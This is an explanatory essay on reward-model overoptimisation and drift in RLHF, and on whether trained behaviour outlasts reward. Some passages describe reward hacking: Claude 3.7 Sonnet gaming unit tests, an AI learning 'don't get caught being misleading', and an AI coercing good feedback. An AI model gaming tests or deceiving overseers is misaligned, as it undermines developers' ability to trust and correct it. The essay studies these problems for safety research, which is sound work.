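Using a KL penalty assumes that a policy has to move far from the reference policy to earn a very high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the size grows.

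Suppose the reference policy's scores exceed a large number t with probability 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 or more, at a KL of only 0.08. Scores above 100,000 occur once in ten billion outputs, and producing them once in 10,000 raises the average by at least as much, at a KL of about 0.001. By producing even higher scores even less often, the policy can reach any average score with almost no KL, so no value of β prevents this. If those scores come from errors in the reward model, the outputs are on average no more useful than before. If scores were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, producing scores above 1,000 even 1% of the time would require a KL of about 5,000.

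The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, looked roughly normal across 16,000 outputs from a chat model. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing dangerous. The best text it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might do better. Capping the reward removes the problem, but where real payoffs are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, a capped reward trains the system to ignore the largest gains and losses.

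Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed but has no upper limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors depend on quality.

In their example of how this can happen, quality follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores every output perfectly except those with quality between −1 and 1, where it adds random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all outputs with extremely high scores are middling ones with large positive errors, so selecting for the highest scores brings average quality back to zero.

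So heavy tails probably aren't the problem with current reward models, but light tails don't make them safe. The KL penalty may work, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Whether KL is the right distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that developers should limit a different distance. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r on the reference policy's behaviour, and they count it as reward hacking when optimisation leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. They then prove a lower bound on the improvement:

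true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far the policy has moved. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8, or 1. If χ² is 16, the bound is −0.5, so the policy may have got worse.

KL averages the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made each output, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself, minus 1. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the KL average and 999 to the χ² average. The χ² penalty therefore penalises outputs that the reference policy almost never produces much more heavily, and the proxy is least trustworthy on those outputs.

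Laidlaw and colleagues also object to comparing policies one action at a time. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by this measure, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on individual actions failed to improve on the reference policy, while one on the states and actions the policy reached cut the loss in true reward by about a third.

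The objection matters much less for ordinary chat training, because the two ways of comparing policies coincide when the model gives a single reply. In a language-model experiment that used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37. Training with a KL penalty raised the score to 16.81, and training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The gap between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, so having a penalty mattered far more than which one was used. The choice of penalty may matter more for agents that take many steps and use tools, since small changes at each step can add up, as they did in the diabetes simulation.

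### Finding the stopping point

None of these methods can find the peak from the reward model's score alone, because the score keeps rising past it. Gao and colleagues used the gold reward to find the peak, and Aouad and colleagues used it to pick the best n for each proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and their formula for choosing the strength in advance uses r, which nobody can calculate without some measure of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same assumption about r.

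Ackermann and colleagues faced the same problem. Ideally they would have penalised the reward model's errors on the policy's current outputs, but measuring those errors requires new comparisons of those outputs, so they used the steepness of the score as a substitute. A curve fitted to an earlier training run can also predict the peak, but fitting A and B requires the primary signal, and their values can change with the reward model and the training method.

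A fixed reward model therefore still needs people to judge some of the new policy's outputs. The number of judgements can be modest, because the peak is broad and the developer only has to compare a few checkpoints. With 400 comparisons between two checkpoints, the win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a true preference of 57% would usually be detectable. Five such tests take 2,000 comparisons, whereas InstructGPT's labellers ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The developer can use these judgements to decide when to stop, without retraining the reward model.

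## The view that trained behaviour can outlast the reward

Once a developer stops training a model, the reward model is usually no longer needed. A chat model answers users using the parameters that training produced, not a score. As long as those parameters stay fixed, the trained behaviour stays too, however inaccurate the reward model has become. According to the third view, even a system that continues to learn can keep what it learned from a reward after the reward ends.

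### Reward as a chisel

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If so, its effects can remain after the reward stops. Turner also argues that a trained system need not be pursuing reward, contrary to a common assumption. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward, and he doubts that reinforcement learning will usually produce one.

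Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot is probably not thinking about the button, so the presses do not strengthen any interest in it. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner asks why the robot would want to press it. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made it care about that.

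Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because selection favours everything that goes along with reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals whose aim is genetic fitness. Theorems showing that some algorithms converge on the highest-reward policy don't settle the matter, because they assume far more exploration than a real agent would do. A real agent may never seek out a reward it hasn't experienced, just as people who have never tried cocaine don't travel across the world to get it.

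If Turner is right, the robot should keep collecting rubbish after the button breaks. A robot that had learned to pursue button presses could stop as soon as it found out the button was broken, without further training. So whether behaviour outlasts a reward depends partly on what the reward reinforced.

The essay reports no experiments, and a case in its footnotes complicates its argument. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He concludes that people care somewhat about reward, and expects the same of AI, though as a secondary motive. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of having it plan ahead with a model of the world. He had also not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model.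 The text used to pretrain such a model already includes a great deal about reward, so the model may produce thoughts about reward that further training could reinforce.

Olli Järviniemi, reviewing the essay, agreed that a trained system is not by definition a reward-seeker. But he later stressed that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. His example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 language model, hacking unit tests, the small checks programmers use to see whether code works. The model may have been pursuing the score, or training may simply have strengthened the habit of making tests pass by any means.

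### Values that protect themselves

Turner also worked with Quintin Pope to develop shard theory, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley summarises in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A shard is an influence on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated by particular situations. When a friend smiles, for instance, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts form a friendship shard, which affects what the person does when a friend is involved.

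A shard might also help to preserve itself. Turner suggests that the robot would decline to press its own button because it could foresee that doing so would make it care about the button and leave the rubbish lying. He thinks people avoid stimulating their own reward systems for the same reason. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the everyday example that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Whether such behaviour in an AI is good for the programmers depends on whether they like the desires it is protecting or want to correct them.

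Byrnes considers this kind of self-protection a strong default but not inevitable, since people are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades. A commenter on his post doubts that every desire makes a person resist losing it. If the quickest way to work runs through a foul-smelling passage, disliking the smell won't make a person object to a mask that blocks it. The commenter argues that a desire leads to resistance only if it concerns how the future will go, unlike an immediate reaction to a smell. Shards are by definition tied to situations, so many of them may not lead to resistance against their own removal.

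A shard can also survive without keeping control of the AI's behaviour. *Value drift threat models* describes a hypothetical AI that has a thousand shards after being trained on measures of helpfulness. One shard happens to match human interests exactly. According to the essay, the AI still isn't safe, because the thousand shards fit together in a way that once optimised those measures, and the other 999 still influence what it does.

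Byrnes's main evidence against lasting shards comes from twins. He says identical twins raised in different families in the same country are about as similar in personality as those raised together. If childhood rewards permanently shaped people's values, different parents should produce noticeably different adults. This is good evidence against lasting effects from ordinary differences between families. But it can't rule out lasting effects from what nearly all families reward, because effects that everyone shares don't show up in a twin study.

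### Why policy-gradient training has no automatic extinction

Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in only two ways, A or B, and training with a reward for A has raised A's probability to 0.65. The developer then removes the reward but continues training, so every output scores 0. The average score is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the update changes nothing. The same would happen if every output scored 5.

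Even an algorithm that didn't subtract the average would leave A's probability alone on average. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of A, and every output scores c. In the simplest policy-gradient update, each A the policy produces raises the parameter in proportion to 0.35c, and each B lowers it in proportion to 0.65c. Since A turns up 65% of the time, the average change is

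0.65 × 0.35c − 0.35 × 0.65c = 0

The more common answer gets more pushes, but each one is smaller. In an algorithm like this, the pushes won't balance exactly in every batch, so A's probability can wander, but nothing pulls it back to its value before training.

Extinction depends on the gap between the reward a learner predicts and the reward it receives. But a policy gradient, on average, responds only to differences between the scores of different outputs. If all outputs lose their reward together, their scores are equal, so on average the gradient does not change the policy.

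A value function trained in the same run would undergo extinction, meaning its predictions would fall to 0. But a language model doesn't use the value function when it writes an answer. In Byrnes's theory of the brain, learned values determine which plans seem appealing, so a plan loses its appeal when its value fades. Turner and Byrnes can therefore both be right about the kind of learner each has in mind.

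The argument requires the remaining scores to be equal. If A takes more words than B and the developer still penalises length, A now scores lower than B, and training will remove it. Similarly, once the treats stop, a dog that has to leave a warm bed to earn a click has a reason to stay there.

### How a KL penalty can undo training

The KL penalty also makes the scores unequal, because it charges for outputs that have become more common. Under it, the best policy is proportional to the reference probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose the reference policy gave A a probability of 0.2, the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, and β is 0.5. Then

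A: 0.2 × e^(1/0.5) = 1.48

B: 0.8 × e^0 = 0.80

P(A) = 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.80) = 0.65

If the developer removes the reward and keeps training under the penalty, both exponents become 0. The best policy is then the reference policy again, and A returns to 0.2.

The policy moves back towards the reference policy because B scores higher than A once the reward is gone. At a probability of 0.65, A is more than three times as likely as it was under the reference policy, which lowers its score by 0.59. B is less than half as likely as it was, which raises its score by 0.41. While the reward lasts, A's net score is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, the same as B's, so training leaves the probabilities alone. Without the reward, A scores −0.59 and B still scores 0.41. This gap of 1 in B's favour equals the reward gap that used to favour A. The two gaps are equal for any β if training had reached the best policy, though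 the gap in B's favour shrinks as A's probability falls.

So a policy under a KL penalty does undergo a kind of extinction, but it returns to the reference policy, which the developer chooses. If the developer makes the trained policy the new reference, the penalty no longer pulls the policy back, and A stays at 0.65.

A weak penalty can make A's return to 0.2 very slow. With β at 0.1, training would have raised A's probability to about 0.9998. The best probability for A is still 0.2 once the reward is removed, but the policy now produces B only about once in 5,500 outputs, so training rarely has a B to compare with A. Under the simplest update, the initial pull on the log-odds is more than a thousand times weaker than it was at 0.65. A later run of ordinary length might end before A's probability had moved noticeably.

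### Other ways to lose the behaviour

Some developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being unpredictable, to keep its outputs varied. If the bonus is the only term left in the score, it pushes the two answers towards equal probability, and the probability of A falls from 0.65 to 0.5.

A value function that adjusts slowly can also do damage, because it may keep predicting an average score of 0.65 for a while after the reward ends. Every output then has an advantage of −0.65, so the update lowers the probability of whatever the policy has just produced. Over many batches these pushes cancel, for the same reason that they do with equal scores. But about 3% of batches of eight outputs will contain only A, and each of those lowers A's probability with nothing in the batch to offset it. PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, limits how far it moves an output's probability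 on each batch, which may shrink the rare large pushes that would have restored the balance.

The lag can also have the opposite effect, because some algorithms credit each step of an answer with the rise in predicted score that follows it. If the value function still predicts a high score after A's usual opening words, it will keep reinforcing those words until its prediction falls. Similarly, a click can keep reinforcing behaviour for a while after the treats have stopped.

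Later training on something else can change the behaviour by accident, because a language model uses many of the same parameters for different tasks. Suppose A's log-odds depend partly on a parameter that a new task also uses, and training on that task changes the parameter enough to lower the log-odds by 1. The probability of A then falls from about 0.65 to about 0.40, and nothing will restore it if the new training includes no prompts that reward A. How often this happens in real language models has to be measured.

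### Byrnes's proposal to pause updates

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of learning that happen side by side. One changes beliefs, as when a person hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other changes desires, as when a person finds a new activity pleasant. Based on this distinction, Byrnes suggests that programmers might be able to pause the updates to an AI's desires while it keeps updating its beliefs, which it has to do to accomplish anything important.

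He calls too much of this updating over-sculpting. For example, an AI whose reward depends on people's feedback might end up forcing them to give good feedback by kidnapping their families. Too little updating, which he calls under-sculpting, can leave the AI with desires that were never quite right.

The simplest plan would be to stop all updates to the AI's desires after a set time. Byrnes rejects this plan because it assumes the AI learns the right desire before it learns to exploit the reward. He expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before it learns "don't be misleading", because people show annoyance when they catch it misleading them. In that case, no stopping point would be early enough.

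Byrnes therefore considers pausing only some updates. A programmer could find the AI's concept of human flourishing, turn it into a very strong desire, and then prevent that desire from fading or any other from becoming as strong. He distinguishes this from a KL penalty, which restrains behaviour rather than desires. A desire can exist without being acted on. For example, Byrnes has never gone to Paris, but his wish to visit is real and could affect what he does later.

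In his theory of compassion, inborn circuits in the brainstem respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a touch, and the brain uses them to train a detector. The detector learns while a person is present. When nobody is there, its learning rate drops to zero, but it can still respond to the mere thought of someone suffering, and that response brings real displeasure. Because the detector isn't learning then, the person's absence doesn't count as an error, and the brain doesn't unlearn its compassion. In effect, the detector alternates between learning continually, as in the extinction formula, and staying fixed, like a frozen reward model.

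Byrnes illustrates the result with a being called Omega, which offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he lets it vaporise a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. He contrasts himself with an AI whose reward depends only on outward behaviour and events. The AI breaks small rules without being noticed, gets what it wants, and learns that breaking rules is generally a good idea when nobody sees. A commenter replied that at least 1–5% of people would keep accepting Omega's offers, and attributed most human decency to dependence on others and fear of getting caught. Byrnes largely agreed, but said his argument needed compassion only as proof that such a design is possible.

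The same arrangement can preserve a mistake. In a phobia, the thought of a spider causes a surge of arousal, which the brain takes as confirmation that arousal was the right response. No signal that garden spiders are harmless corrects the mistake. Byrnes says the fear may survive thousands of encounters and that losing it may require carefully designed exposure therapy.

### What pausing costs

One drawback is that the result depends on the path training takes. If updates continue until an AI's desires match its reward function, programmers can at least study the function and work out which strategies it would reward. If updates stop earlier, the AI keeps whatever desires it acquired first. Those may depend on its training environment, the kinds of pattern it learns most easily, or even the random numbers at the start of training. Byrnes considers this a minor problem, because people could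 still make some reasonable guesses.

He is more worried about how an AI would apply its old concepts to new situations. Suppose an AI wants to be helpful and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Some of what people mean by "helpful" favours doing this, and some counts against it. A person would imagine the case from several angles and consult their feelings. An AI with fixed desires and no human social instincts might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might even replace the old concept with new ones that it doesn't care about.

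Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because "human flourishing" is largely another word for "good". They use their whole moral sense to judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing, so the concept seems to work well in new cases, but an AI would have only the concept to go on.

Commenters objected that Claude Opus, then a current language model, already makes sensible moral judgements about unfamiliar cases. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection in a footnote to the post, arguing that science-fiction cases are not really new to a model trained on text full of such stories. Replying to one commenter, he accepts that present language models are basically fine, which he attributes mostly to their imitation of human writing. But he expects reinforcement learning to influence models' behaviour more and more, and later AI to do without such imitation altogether. His worry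 depends on that forecast, though the commenters have good evidence about present models.

Ordinary changes can also make a fixed policy outdated. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, criticise the common practice of deploying an agent that no longer learns and retraining it only when its performance drops. They identify four sources of change after deployment and argue that an agent should keep learning if it can't behave optimally but still receives a reward that evaluates its behaviour. The agent could then correct outdated behaviour, but somebody would have to keep the reward accurate for as long as the agent was in use.

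## How a reward model loses accuracy during and after training

A frozen reward model loses accuracy only when something around it changes: the policy's outputs, users' prompts, people's judgements, or the facts behind those judgements. Outputs change only while somebody is training the policy, but they can then change a great deal within hours. Prompts and opinions change more slowly, whether or not anybody is training.

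### When the policy's outputs change

Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017, when an agent trained on their frozen reward predictor learned to volley endlessly in Pong. In their simulated robotics tasks, every version they compared used 700 labels, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the failure, at least in those tasks.

*Llama 2* (2023) gives a similar reason for updating the reward models used to train Meta's chat models. Meta's researchers collected human comparisons in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning they gathered comparisons of outputs from the latest chat models. They wrote that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without these newer comparisons, but they cited earlier work for this claim and did not report how far an old reward model's accuracy had fallen.

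Collecting more comparisons of the old outputs may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if a reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the old outputs generally doesn't best fit the new ones, even with unlimited data.

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length x, in hundreds of words, and equals 4x − x², which peaks at 200 words. Labellers compare answers of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. The fitted line slopes upwards, so it ranks all of these pairs correctly. Training then pushes the policy towards answers of 250 to 350 words, where shorter is better and the line gets every pair wrong. More comparisons of short answers would not correct this. A more flexible reward model could represent the curve, but it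 would still need some long answers to learn where quality starts to fall.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, tested whether a reward model loses accuracy during training. They had the policy write two responses to each of 1,000 training prompts and recorded the difference between the reward model's scores for the two. Before reinforcement learning, many of the differences were large. Their variance shrank as training went on, and by the end most were close to zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.75 means the reward model assigns a 68% probability to a person preferring the higher-scoring response, while a difference of 0.05 means it assigns only 51%. Dou and colleagues concluded that the reward model was gradually losing its ability to tell responses apart.

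Nearly equal scores are a mistake only if people would still see a difference between the responses. Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highly, so its two responses may have become about equally good. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also saw scores bunch together late in training and linked this to the responses growing more alike. Dou and colleagues showed that the scores had moved closer together, but they didn't compare the score differences with human judgements, so their result doesn't show that the scores had become less accurate.

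Training can suffer when a reward model's scores for different responses move closer together. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, score several responses to the same prompt and divide each advantage by the spread of the scores, which magnifies tiny differences when the spread is small. Huang and colleagues point out that if noise in the scores exceeds the real differences in quality, training may reinforce some responses and suppress others at random.

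In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the accuracy of an English-trained reward model on inputs they had deliberately changed. They started with English posts, each with two summaries that people had compared, and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They then checked how often the model still picked the summary people had preferred.

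| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points and raised its calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. Translating the posts lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

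LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed the responses only a little, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. When they changed nearly everything, confidence fell too, and the calibration error was lower than on unaltered text. The overconfidence on slightly altered text is a problem for training because a policy produces mildly unfamiliar outputs long before it produces gibberish.

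These figures show that a reward model can lose several points of accuracy on new outputs with little sign of the loss in its confidence. They don't measure how much accuracy it would lose during a training run, because reinforcement learning doesn't usually turn English summaries into French ones, and machine translation may obscure the difference that made people prefer one summary.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't always fall during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model scored a small language model's answers during training, and the researchers checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers for all 100 training steps, and the policy never learned to get more reward than its accuracy justified. Its answers grew longer, but length alone didn't raise the reward.

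That run was short, and its questions had right answers. In open-ended chat, where style affects people's preferences, a policy has more ways to raise its score without improving. The overoptimisation curves show this happening when a larger reward model stands in for human judgement. So a reward model can become inaccurate as the policy changes, but how much accuracy it loses depends on the task, the reward model and how far the policy has moved.

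### When the prompts change

The results for translated posts suggest that new prompts reduce a reward model's accuracy less than new outputs do. Even when LeVine and colleagues replaced the prompts with random words, accuracy fell less than they had expected.

If a reward model can pick the preferred summary without a readable post, it must be scoring summaries largely on qualities that don't depend on the post, such as fluency. That works when both summaries are about the right post, but it would fail when the more fluent answer addresses the wrong question. New prompts also bring new kinds of answers. If a developer's users start asking for legal advice, the reward model will have to score unfamiliar responses as well as unfamiliar questions, which is closer to the last row of the table.

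Real prompts differ a lot between groups of users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied WildChat, a collection of a million requests sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. It measured overlap with MAUVE, a score that falls towards 0 as two sets of text become less alike. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between prompts from different places. Opening a service in a new country may therefore change its prompts much more than running it for another year in the same country.

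They also tested whether the shift mattered by comparing, for each test period, a model fine-tuned on earlier prompts with one whose training data ran up to that period. In one example, the older model lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from four months later, tied 15% and won about 30%. Across all the shifts they tested, models trained on prompts from a different time, place or type of user lost 73% of comparisons on average.

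However, Seegmiller and Preum tested models that answer prompts, not models that score answers, and used GPT-4o as the judge. Writing a good answer to an unfamiliar request may be harder for a model than recognising one. Their results are good evidence that prompts change, but weak evidence of how much accuracy a reward model loses as a result.

### When people or the facts change

The right score for an output can change even if prompts and outputs stay the same. Labellers' preferences can change, as when they tire of long answers, and so can the facts. For example, a programming answer that recommends the current version of a library becomes bad advice when the library's developers stop supporting that version.

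Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, modeled changing preferences by letting each output's score in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the date. They then trained policies with a version of DPO that multiplies a comparison's weight by a factor such as 0.95 for each step of age. If preferences change after step 80 of 100, only 20% of the comparisons reflect current preferences, but a factor of 0.95 gives them about 65% of the weight.

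In tests by Son and colleagues, discounting old comparisons improved accuracy by as much as 20 points when a late change reversed most of the labels. In one set of experiments, though, it made little difference unless the change reversed more than about 70% of them, which would be a drastic change of taste. The researchers created all the drift themselves, for example by switching from one reward model's labels to another's, or by gradually blending American opinions into German ones. Their work therefore shows how training could cope with drift, but it doesn't measure how much drift occurs in practice.

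Few studies have measured real drift. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions over at most two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

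Some of the disagreement between a person's earlier and later answers is noise rather than drift. Someone who randomly departs from their usual choice 10% of the time will give two different answers to the same question 18% of the time, whether the answers are an hour or a year apart. This noise limits how accurate any reward model can be, but it doesn't make an old reward model worse than a new one. Drift should make disagreement grow with time.

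Keswani and colleagues found signs of growth. They fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. For the least stable participants, prediction errors also rose over time. But some participants began considering fewer facts about the patients, which could mean that they had settled on what mattered or that they were bored. A reward model refitted to their latest answers might learn the effects of boredom on their choices. Keswani and colleagues therefore ask which answers a developer should train on when a person's earlier and later choices conflict.

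Preference data can still be useful after a much longer gap. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on ratings that people had given two years earlier. They then asked 530 of those people to compare the fine-tuned models with a generic one, without telling them which was which. On the whole, people preferred the models trained on the old ratings. But the researchers didn't train a model on fresh ratings for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy the old ratings had lost. The fine-tuned models were also wordier and more flattering, and a lasting taste for those traits could explain some of the preference.

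People may also revise a judgement because they learn how the advice turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser tool that asks people to rate an AI answer immediately and again after they have had time to act on it. In a two-week trial, the later judgements differed from the immediate ones, but the trial had only eight participants, too few to estimate how often this happens. A reward model fitted to immediate ratings could be wrong as soon as it is finished, even without any drift.

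### Why a fixed benchmark can miss the loss

Developers often test reward models on a fixed set of labelled pairs. If both the model and the test set are frozen, the test result stays the same even when the model scores the policy's latest outputs inaccurately.

Huang and colleagues built a reward model that takes the policy's internal activations as an extra input, and they refit a small part of it at every training step. After training, two versions of this model picked the preferred response in 77.4% and 78.6% of pairs from a fixed test set, against 72.3% for an ordinary frozen reward model. The frozen model would also have scored 72.3% before training, so the gap of five or six points doesn't measure accuracy lost through freezing. The comparison shows that the new method produced a reward model that was more accurate on the test pairs, but it doesn't show how accurate either model was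 on the policy's final outputs.

Scores on a fixed test are also a poor guide to which reward model will train the best policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a widely used test of reward models, lists eight strong reward models that were well matched to the policy being trained. Their test scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest test score produced the best policy by a small margin.

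*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set predicted training results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered at once, but the order often reversed when the researchers used them to train policies for creative writing. These experiments compare different reward models rather than following one over time, but they still give developers good reason to test a reward model on the outputs it is about to score.

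### Comparing the reward model with fresh judgements

A direct test is to sample pairs of outputs from the current policy, ask people which they prefer, and count how often the reward model agrees. Suppose it agreed with people on 75 of 100 pairs when it was new, and agrees on 58 of 100 pairs from the current policy. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100) ≈ 0.066

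The drop of 17 percentage points is about 2.6 standard errors. If the true agreement rate hadn't changed, a gap this large in either direction would occur about one time in 100. The size of the drop is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 30 points. A developer would need about 1,250 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 70%. *Llama 2* describes holding out 1,000 pairs from every batch, so tests of roughly this size are practical for a large laboratory.

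A real drop in agreement doesn't prove that the reward model has become less accurate, because the new pairs may be harder. As the Llama 2 models improved, their outputs became more alike in quality and labellers found fewer clear winners. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of pairs where they called one output significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they called the difference negligible or were unsure. If a test contained only these two kinds of pair, and the model's accuracy on each stayed the same, a fall in the share of clear pairs from 78% to 13% would lower agreement from 75% to 58%, which is the whole drop in the invented case.

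A second labeller can help rule this out. If two people agree with each other on 78% of the old pairs and 60% of the new ones, the pairs have become harder and the reward model has not got worse. If they still agree on 77% of the new pairs, the problem is in the reward model. Labellers can also record how strong each preference is, so that the developer can compare clear old pairs with clear new ones.

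If the policy has learned to pad every answer, both of its outputs in a pair will be padded, and the reward model may rank them correctly while scoring both too high. The developer should therefore include pairs that compare a current output with one from an earlier version of the policy. They should also do extra checks on outputs with unusually high scores, because a random sample may contain few that exploit the reward model.

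To find the cause of a drop in accuracy, the developer can change one thing at a time. First, people can judge the old pairs again. If the reward model now agrees with them less, their judgements have changed, or the new labellers differ from the old ones. Next, the developer can have the current policy answer the old prompts, which shows the effect of new outputs. Finally, a saved copy of the early policy can answer the new prompts, which shows the effect of new prompts. The same people should judge all three sets, following the same instructions, so that differences between labellers aren't mistaken for changes in preferences.

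Checking a reward model's accuracy is much cheaper when the task has verifiable answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* could test every training sample because it had an answer key, whereas a chat model's developer has to pay for each judgement.

### What would show how often to refresh

Llama 2's developers refreshed their preference data before each round of tuning, but that schedule may not suit other models. Finding the right interval would require an experiment that separates the effect of changes in the policy from the effect of elapsed time.

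Researchers could freeze one reward model and save copies of the policy at several KL divergences from the reference policy. Two labellers would judge each pair of answers from each copy straight away. Every few months, new labellers would judge the same pairs, along with the saved policies' answers to recent prompts. *HorizonBench* (2026) uses a similar design for personal preferences, asking the same people to rate their preferences in seven successive surveys. It also asks them to forecast their later ratings, which could show whether labellers know which of their judgements will last.

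The result would be two rates of loss, one per unit of KL and one per month, each measured against how well people agree with one another. Suppose the reward model's agreement with people falls by one point for every 10 units of KL and by one point every six months, and the developer can tolerate a loss of five points. If the losses are steady, the developer needs new comparisons after 50 units of KL during training, or after two and a half years if the policy doesn't change, and sooner if training and time both reduce agreement. If agreement instead fell by one point a month, the developer would need new comparisons every five months even without training the policy.

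## Whether retraining the reward model repairs it

When a policy has moved to outputs that its reward model scores inaccurately, developers can collect human comparisons of those outputs and retrain the reward model on them. This can fail if the comparisons don't reveal the reward model's mistakes. It can also fail if the policy has learned to exploit those mistakes and keeps producing the same kinds of outputs after the reward model stops rewarding them.

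### The theoretical case for renewal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a proxy objective. A machine then increases that objective as far as limited resources allow.

One example in the paper is a system that ranks posts. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, but the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so once that limit is reached, increasing one means reducing another. The designer uses revenue plus engagement as the proxy because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

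Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system raises its proxy, revenue plus engagement, by drawing equally on diversity and well-being. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The proxy has then risen from 2 to 14.1, while the total has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value.

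Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimizing a fixed proxy will eventually push total value below any given level, whatever method the machine uses. First, any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either impossible or bad on balance, which is typical when each further gain is worth less or requires giving up more. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. In the ranking example, the damage is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0.

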